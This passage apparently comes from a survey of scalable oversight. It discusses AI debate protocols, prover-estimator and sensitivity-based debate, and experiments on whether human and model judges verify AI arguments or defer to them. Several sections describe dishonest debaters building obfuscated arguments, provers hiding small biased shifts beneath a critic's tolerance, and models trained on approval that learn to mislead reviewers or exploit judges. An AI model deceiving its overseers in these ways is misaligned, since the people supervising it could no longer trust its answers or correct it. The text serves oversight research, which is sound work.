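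She may also be unable to pass her evidence on to others. Suppose you name the wine correctly ten times and your spouse writes down every glass and every answer. Your spouse now has excellent evidence that the wines taste different, but a friend who reads the notes has much less, because the two of you could have made them up. Like the friend, a colleague who reads the record of the overseer's questions and the AI's answers has to trust that she chose the questions at random and kept them secret until she asked them.

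## Can a second AI's objections let a human judge verify the first AI's argument?

The organiser who drew requirements at random needed 149 draws to be fairly sure of finding one conflict in a conference schedule. If a second AI had told her that Lee was on a panel during the keynote, she could have looked up those two sessions and found the conflict at once. She wouldn't have had to trust the second AI, because she could have checked its claim against the records. In this method, which researchers call debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge decides which one wins.

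### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate in front of a human judge. Two AIs each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave her the most true and useful information. In one example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has nothing left to say that it expects would change her mind.

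When the AIs debate Alaska and Bali, each reply attacks the previous one. The debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, without listing everything worth knowing about either place.

Irving and colleagues show with the counting of prime numbers how one path can settle a question that the judge couldn't answer herself. There are 1,028 primes up to 8,192. Suppose that one AI, the prover, claims there are 1,029, because it wrongly includes 8,051. The other AI, the critic, disputes this:

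1. The prover splits the range in half and gives a count for each part, 564 primes up to 4,096 and 465 above that. The judge confirms that these add up to 1,029.
2. The critic says which count is wrong. Here it is the second, which should be 464.
3. The prover splits that half in two, the critic again picks the part with the wrong count, and so on.
4. After 13 splits, only the number 8,051 is left. The prover has to say that it is prime, and the critic replies that it is 83 times 97.

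The judge has done 13 additions and Ruth's multiplication without having to count the primes. If the prover had given the right total and the right count for every part, the critic would have had no error to lead her to. The same debate about all the numbers of up to 100 digits would take only about 333 splits.

Checking one path can be enough because the critic helps choose it. A good critic would have steered the debate to any part of the count that was wrong, so if the prover's claims hold up on that path, the judge also has evidence about the parts she didn't check. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Nobody can examine every possible continuation, but a novice can count the score after two strong players finish a game, and the result is evidence about which of them played better.

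"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a mathematical version, in which the judge is an efficient algorithm and the AIs have unlimited computing power. If one AI gives the judge something to check, such as a pair of factors, the judge can settle any question in the class called NP. Adding a critic lets the judge settle claims of the form "there is a move that works against every reply", and each further exchange adds another layer of move and reply. If longer questions can have longer debates, and both AIs argue as well as possible, the judge can settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

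The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a prover that writes down the result of every step in a long computation, where each step combines two earlier results. Suppose there are about a million steps. The critic names one that it says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus the step's result and its two inputs, which are one bit each, for a total of 23 bits. If the computation were a thousand times longer, she would have to read only ten more bits. This result also assumes that the AIs have unlimited computing power.

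### Checking a step or ranking the debaters

A judge who multiplies 83 by 97 has her own reason to reject the prover's total, regardless of which AI is more reliable. But suppose the critic had challenged the lower half by mistake, and the debate had ended on a number that the prover had classified correctly. The judge would then have checked only one number out of 8,192. That would justify accepting the total only if the critic would probably have found any error.

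When an objection succeeds, the judge can often confirm it without trusting the critic. When no objection succeeds, how much she learns depends on how good the critic is, which the debate itself may not show. Suppose she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and she never upholds an objection to a true claim. If the critic exposes 90% of false claims, a claim that survives has about a 91% chance of being true. If the critic exposes only 30%, the chance is about 59%.

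A judge who can't settle the last step herself may still pick a winner, perhaps because one AI answered every objection and the other didn't. This is Goldman's indirect justification, so she may have a good reason to believe the winner, but she is still deferring.

For a judge to verify the prover's claim through a debate, four things have to be true:

- She can settle the last step on grounds that don't rest on either AI's word.
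- She can see how the claim depends on that step.
- The prover can't change its earlier statements after hearing an objection.
- The critic would probably have led her to a flaw if there had been one.

Software can meet the first two conditions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to what one library function does. The first AI cites the documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

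Irving and colleagues tested the third condition in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time when its opponent could change its answer during the debate.

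The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, and a critic might also have learned not to report some flaws. Researchers could plant errors in good arguments and count how many the critic finds, but a capable prover may be able to hide errors better than the researchers can.

### A flaw that neither AI can find

Even a capable and honest critic can fail to find the flaw in an argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described tests in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so it must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

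They illustrate the problem with a large number. Suppose a prover claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes that neither AI can find. Both AIs can work out that it isn't prime, using the kind of remainder calculation that the AI gave Ines. The prover divides the possible factors up to the square root into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the critic can't work out which. If the prover keeps splitting whichever range the critic picks, and the critic guesses each time, the chance that the range still contains a factor after 20 splits is less than one in a million.

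The critic can give its own argument from the remainder. But the prover can reply that there must be an error somewhere in that argument, though it can't say where, and the critic says the same about the prover's argument. The judge has two long arguments, and almost every step she checks in either one is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the critic might be able to explain why calculating a remainder is much easier than finding a factor. But as far as they could tell, for every physics question they studied, a debater could make an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer. The debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and would help its case, but has about an even chance of being false if its answer is wrong. It assumes the claim is true, then adds another. With ten unrelated claims like this, each sounds plausible, but the chance that at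 least one is false is 1,023 in 1,024.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Some of Barnes and Christiano's had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater on a final statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably more certainty than a judge could be expected to have.

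They concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would find a flaw if there were one. The argument would then have to be fairly short or robust, much as with the single-prover methods in the previous section.

One way to avoid the problem is to make the prover write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a method like this, in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing power. But many arguments are too long to write out in full, and debate was originally attractive because it didn't require doing so.

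### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in June 2025, doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. The critic only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, so they call it the estimator. Somewhat simplified, a debate works like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer. The prover earns a small reward if the estimator agrees with it.
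2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, or makes no bet. It also splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover wins or loses its bet.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, her judgment settles the last bet.

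The bets get larger each round. An estimator that lies at the start must eventually contradict itself or the human judge, and it then loses more than it gained earlier.

Suppose the prover claims that the 617-digit number is prime, and splits the possible factors into four ranges. The estimator can determine that one range contains a factor, but not which one. It therefore assigns a 0% chance that the number is prime and a 75% chance that any given range contains no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either. If it picks a range at random and bets that 75% is too low, it wins 25 points three times out of four and loses 75 points the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it can no longer win just because nobody can find the flaw.

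A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose the prover claims that 8,053 is prime because none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it. The estimator falsely says that exactly one of them does, and gives each a 23 in 24 chance of not dividing it. The prover knows this is false, but whichever prime it disputes, the estimator's probability is off by only about four percentage points.

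Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If the probability of each smaller claim is wrong by some amount, the probability of the conclusion can be wrong by at most ρ times that amount. For the 24 divisions, ρ is 24. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

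In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can provably win against any estimator if the prover's argument is stable and the prover knows the answers to all the smaller claims. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can provably win on average with only moderately more computing power, even if the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

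The second result is an average over many questions, so training can reward a prover for being right, but a judge can't infer from one debate that the winner was right. Each extra claim in a split also multiplies the estimator's computation by about eight, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three further authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

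### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. The critic can then show that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of the smaller claims, in which case the prover loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

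Suppose the prover claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some assumption, and lists 66 that do. If that claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 don't belong on the list. Checking one listed paper at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a mistake, and checking 11 would find at least one over 95% of the time. If the prover listed only 50 papers, a single mistake could overturn its claim, and the critic might have to check every paper to find it. Under this method, the critic can instead win by objecting that the argument is too fragile.

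Deciding whether a paper supports the assumption may require its own argument. If there are three levels of such arguments, each with a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. The judge could run 191 debates, make one judgment at the end of each, and have a 95% chance of exposing the claim. Checking every part herself would take about 970,000 judgments if every claim split into 99 parts.

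This method gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it uses only the judgments people give and no information about how they reach them.

The critic only has to know how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims, not which of them is false. Choosing claims at random is enough to find the flaw, so the judge doesn't need to trust that a skilled critic would have found it. She is verifying the conclusion much as the overseer did who read 29 randomly chosen customer complaints. But many important arguments, like the one about overtime pay, are fragile, and for those the judge still needs to check the decisive step herself or have a critic that can find the flaw.

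### Debates with human judges

These theorems don't show how well people judge real debates. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a text that they couldn't see but the debaters could. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

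Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. With AI systems, judges did about as well with debate (78%) as with a single adviser (80%). Judges could also be overconfident, as in the human debates, where those who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time.

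Two studies from 2024 used language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from the judge. Training the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues also tested tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from debaters telling the judge what was in the text, rather than from exposing bad arguments.

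*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate worked better than a single adviser for all five kinds of judge it compared. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Language models prompted to answer as particular kinds of people did better, at up to 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged a single debate. The questions were about developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words.

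Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but more than 40% of the judges still chose the false statement afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could probably check little of what the AIs said. Someone who knows nothing about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s can't settle a dispute about it by reading 600 words from two AIs, and may well have to choose the AI that sounds more expert.

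Speaking order can also affect the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that when debaters took turns, judges significantly favoured the one who spoke second. More encouragingly, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Yet their arguments for positions they didn't believe got higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance.

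### Does the judge check the critic's objection?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly examines whether judges check objections or take them on trust. In its experiment, a weaker language model judged a stronger one on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

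Elasky and colleagues scored each judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect answers. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated what the critic said as a claim to check. For example, a critic might give an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its disagreement as testimony and checked answers much less often once it had spoken. A second AI can therefore make a judge less likely to verify an answer.

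With only five pairs of models, this is more a hypothesis than an established rule, and human judges may behave differently. But the evidence suggests an objection helps most when it gives the judge something to check. Rebuttals added little, since the judges did about equally well when Elasky and colleagues removed them and left only the opening statements.

Carro and colleagues also had mixed results with language models as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may have been due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model to save time can't assume that debate will make that model more accurate.

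### When the judge is wrong

Even if the critic finds the decisive step, the judge may misjudge it. Theorems about debate mostly leave this possibility out. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses define correctness by human judgment, so in those analyses the judge can't be wrong about the last step.

Suppose a debate about the overtime claim comes down to whether the employee's job is exempt, and the judge decides that it is because the employee's title includes the word "manager". In the formal model, the AI that said the company owed nothing has won correctly, but a court may disagree. The judge has at most verified that the conclusion follows from judgments that people like her would make. That may be enough when people's judgments are the standard, as when the question is whether readers will find a clause clear, but not when the question is whether a bridge will hold.

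People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that a prover could therefore open with a falsehood the judge believes, and that the critic might never persuade her otherwise. AIs trained on such verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's errors, a behavior researchers call judge hacking. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly.

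A few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many mistakes in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how AIs learn the right answers only from the judge's verdict on each debate. It identifies problems where the AIs would make at most *d* mistakes in total if every verdict were right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. If *d* is 20, ten wrong verdicts could therefore cause on the order of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of extra mistakes can stay much closer to the number of wrong labels.

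### What the critic has no reason to dispute

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The prover can show that it is unsafe with only true evidence, chosen to hint at neglected maintenance. The critic wins by showing that the bridge is safe, so it has no reason to argue about who caused the damage.

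The paper proves a mathematical version of this. In its debates, the prover reports a probability at each step, and the critic can object if a report is too inaccurate. Both AIs estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules must allow small errors. The prover can therefore shift all its reports slightly upwards if some hidden hypothesis is true, and slightly downwards if it is false. Each shift is too small for the critic to object to, and the prover wins about as often as before. But over a long debate the shifts reveal whether the hypothesis is true, just as 100,000 tosses, but not ten, would reveal that a coin lands heads 51% of the time.

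This theorem is only about how much information a debate carries. It doesn't show that a judge would notice that information or come to believe anything false. For the risk of false beliefs, the paper cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can manipulate people's beliefs without saying anything directly false.

The paper's partial remedy is to let the critic object to the average error over many reports, which exposes smaller shifts but gives the judge more to check. Barnes and Christiano had a different remedy for true statements that mislead when put together, which was to let the debaters argue about which answer the statements support as a whole. That helps if the misleading impression is about the question under debate. If the judge of the bridge debate also wants to know whether poor maintenance caused the damage, she needs a separate debate in which the critic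 has a reason to dispute it.

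## Do people who review AI reasoning tell good arguments from bad ones?

Most people who review an AI's work read an answer and the argument for it, then approve or reject the answer, with no second AI to raise objections. Researchers can test whether these reviewers are verifying or deferring by giving them a mix of correct and wrong arguments and comparing how often they accept each kind.

Suppose Dana accepts 90% of correct arguments and 85% of wrong ones, while Felix accepts 90% and 20%. The difference between the two rates is a reviewer's discrimination, which is 5 percentage points for Dana and 70 for Felix. Discrimination is zero for Omar, who accepts everything, and would also be zero for someone who tossed a coin. Dana is close to deferring, because she accepts wrong arguments almost as often as correct ones. Her approval is therefore very weak evidence that an argument is correct,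 with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, compared with 4.5 for Felix's.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the AI is right 95% of the time, Dana makes the right decision about 86% of the time, Felix about 90% and Omar 95%. But of the 100 wrong arguments in every 2,000, Dana would accept 85, Felix 20 and Omar all 100. If the AI were right only half the time, Dana's accuracy would fall to about 53%, while Felix's would still be 85%.

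A reviewer can accept correct arguments much more often than wrong ones without verifying them. She may have learned that the AI is good at surgery and bad at law, and accept or reject its answers by subject without reading them. But a reviewer who accepts wrong arguments nearly as often as correct ones is not verifying them.

### Explanations that made errors convincing

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to fool fact-checkers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

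The researchers divided the workers into five groups and gave each group different help. The table shows how often each group reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, although only the groups that read ChatGPT's explanation knew its verdict.

| What the workers saw | Same verdict when ChatGPT was right | Same verdict when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
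| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims about as accurately (74%) as people who read the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they accepted nearly two thirds of ChatGPT's errors. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

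Even the workers who saw only the claim agreed with ChatGPT 10 percentage points more often when it was right, presumably because it tended to fail on harder claims. The explanation therefore widened this gap by only about 12 points. With 16 people in each group, these estimates are rough.

The workers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. More capable models probably make fewer obvious contradictions like this, so looking for them has become a less useful way to catch errors.

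Training can also remove the signs that reviewers look for, as it did when Wen and colleagues trained models on a stand-in for human approval. Reviewers then accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. When the researchers trained a model on the public's preferences between chatbots, reviewers accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about a passage, up from 46.7%.

The reviewers kept up their effort. They used their full three minutes on the passages, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540), and wrote more varied tests for them. But the programs were harder to read, so the reviewers had to rely on those tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When a model trained on actual correctness was wrong, it misled reviewers far less often.

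Both experiments used AI systems that are now outdated. Wen and colleagues' models had about 7 billion parameters, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. But reviewers have had similar trouble in more recent studies.

### Research that confirmed what the AI had said

People might do better with more time and access to other sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers in Britain. Each answered 48 questions with two options, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they followed these steps:

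1. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing any help.
2. They read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was in fact right 75% of the time.
3. They gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This group got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted GPT-4's answers would have got 75%. Participants therefore spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had deferred.

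The accuracy figures alone don't show how well the participants told right answers from wrong ones. An accuracy of 74% would fit people who accepted 90% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones, but also people who accepted 80% and 44%. The participants' probabilities are more informative. These moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so the participants could tell the difference to some extent. But on average, their research still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

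This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. That is good reasoning only if their search would probably have turned up a contradiction if the AI were wrong. Someone new to evidence law could search for 20 minutes and find nothing against a wrong answer.

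Experts judged that, on average, only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had answered wrongly were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. An AI that has misunderstood a question may also be wrong about how to settle it.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and did best when they exchanged none. This suggests that some people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

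Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions, and a model gets 60% right, both among the questions she knows and among those she doesn't. If she defers to the model only on the questions she doesn't know, she will get 72% right (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), compared with the model's 60%. She will accept all of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, which gives her a discrimination of 30 points. But she can do this without assessing any arguments, and her advantage disappears when the questions are too hard for her to know any of the answers.

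### Cognitive surrender

The participants in that experiment would have needed specialist knowledge to check the answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that most people can check. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents.

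People could consult GPT-4o about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the main laboratory experiment (359 participants), those with access consulted it a little over half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so their discrimination was about 13 points.

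People without access to the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77% compared with 65%, though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term may overstate what some participants did, because many people reach the tempting answer by themselves. Someone who worked on the puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having surrendered. But the AI's wrong answers must have changed some people's answers, because accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5%.

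Across all the experiments, when people consulted an AI that was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, gave the right answer instead 19.7% of the time, and gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors, and those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The study's AI was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect might be different with a reliable one. An overseer who can't follow an argument should often say "I can't tell", since rejecting the claim for that reason may be as much of a mistake as accepting it.

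### Do explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached that answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can only solve the maze herself or take the AI's word. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall, much as Ruth could multiply 83 by 97. If it does cross a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there might still be another way through.

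Most explanations in this field don't help people check the AI's answer. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that influenced it most, such as age and number of previous arrests. A judge may learn something about the AI from this list, but she can't use it to work out whether this defendant will reoffend. She may become more confident for no good reason if the factors seem sensible, and she may find a way to explain any that seem odd.

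Fok and Weld tested their theory on 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They checked whether people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. They judged that the explanations made verification possible in five tasks. Complementary performance occurred in all five, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

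The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations made verification possible after the results were known, and five successes is a small number. One of the five is from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, whose results on factual questions may be due to people deferring when they didn't know the answer. But Fok and Weld seem to be counting a different part of that experiment, which used questions about a long text, and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern of deference there.

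Complementary performance is a demanding test, but people can't pass it just by trusting the AI more. They can become more accurate that way. When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them trust it more will raise their accuracy, even an empty explanation. ChatGPT's explanations raised the accuracy of the workers in Si and colleagues' study from 59% to 74%, but believing every explanation would have raised it to 78%.

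Later results fit the theory if being able to check an explanation is necessary but not sufficient, since reviewers may not check it. Anyone could have checked the answer to a puzzle like the one about the bat and ball, but Shaw and Nave's participants still followed about 80% of the wrong answers. In Si and colleagues' study, workers who had both the passages and the explanation could have checked the explanation against the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for workers who had only the passages, a difference that could be due to chance.

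### Prompts, feedback and critiques

A common suggestion is that reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. According to Fok and Weld, seeing an explanation first can keep people's own judgement too close to it. But all the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave their own estimate first, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without deciding first. In a preliminary experiment on the same subjects, people were right only 55% of the time before they consulted the AI, so their first answers were close to guesses. Deciding first probably helps more when reviewers have some knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer.

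Another approach is "cognitive forcing", which means designing the task so that people stop and think before they accept a suggestion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 2021 test by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. This is some evidence that people accept bad suggestions partly because they don't think about them enough, though thinking harder can't give them a fact about surgery that they don't know.

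Rewards can help if people also find out when they are wrong. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. They followed 92.2% of the AI's right answers and 57.7% of its wrong ones, compared with 87.6% and 80.0% for the other half. Their discrimination was about 35 points instead of 8. However, the rewarded half still solved fewer puzzles when the AI was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no access to it (64.2%).

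The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, found no significant effect from a possible £6 bonus. But that bonus was a much less direct reward, because it depended on whether another AI could learn from the participant's way of questioning. Participants also got no feedback after each question. If feedback made the difference, it will be hard to provide in real oversight, because somebody has to know the right answers already. An organisation could still train reviewers on old cases it has since settled.

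Showing people arguments for both sides reduces overreliance, but it also makes them less accurate when a single explanation would have been right. When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, workers in Si and colleagues' study were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw arguments for both sides. When the single explanation was right, their accuracy was 87%, compared with 73% with both sides. The workers who read both sides often just chose the more convincing one. For example, both arguments about the baseball manager Joe Torre gave his total as 2,326 wins, but one ranked it third in history and the other fifth, and a reader can't tell which ranking is right from the quality of the prose.

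Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment had a similar result. They asked 192 people to question GPT-3.5 about four questions each. Half of them first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

Critiques written by an AI are potentially more useful, because they can help the reviewer decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which such critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The reviewer is verifying only if she checks the alleged flaw herself, as when a critic points one out in a debate.

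### Dividing an argument among several judges

A long argument might be easier to check if several people each judged a small part of it. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and supported the smaller claims with quotations. A second expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

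Each judge saw a single step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely that step's claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined the judges' estimates and accepted an argument only if every step passed, because one bad step can invalidate the argument.

With no evidence, people were right about only 20 of 51 claims. With the most detailed arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so its acceptance rate was about 38 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. But the researchers chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing which worked best. Under another reasonable rule, which required the median estimate for each step to be above 75%, the method accepted 6 true claims and 4 false ones, and the difference fell to 9 points.

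The result depended so much on the rule because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave false claims a more than 50% chance of being true. The researchers concluded that the method was too brittle to rely on, even for arguments of only a few steps.

Some steps were misleading because the judges saw so little of the text. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. Quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. The whole review made it clear that the writer meant immature adults, since one of them was a college graduate. But the second expert could answer only with short quotations, and no short quotation showed this.

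Judges also found it hard to notice missing evidence. In one argument, the smaller claims established that a reviewer was pleased that a politically charged film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that he was pleased its political message was spreading, when he actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the argument was obviously false, but the smaller claims didn't establish the main one.

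Dividing the work can also lead people to reject good arguments, because each extra step gives a judge another chance to make a mistake. Mistakes were especially likely here, since deciding whether a few quotations support a claim about a film takes much more judgement than checking whether two sessions in a schedule overlap.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

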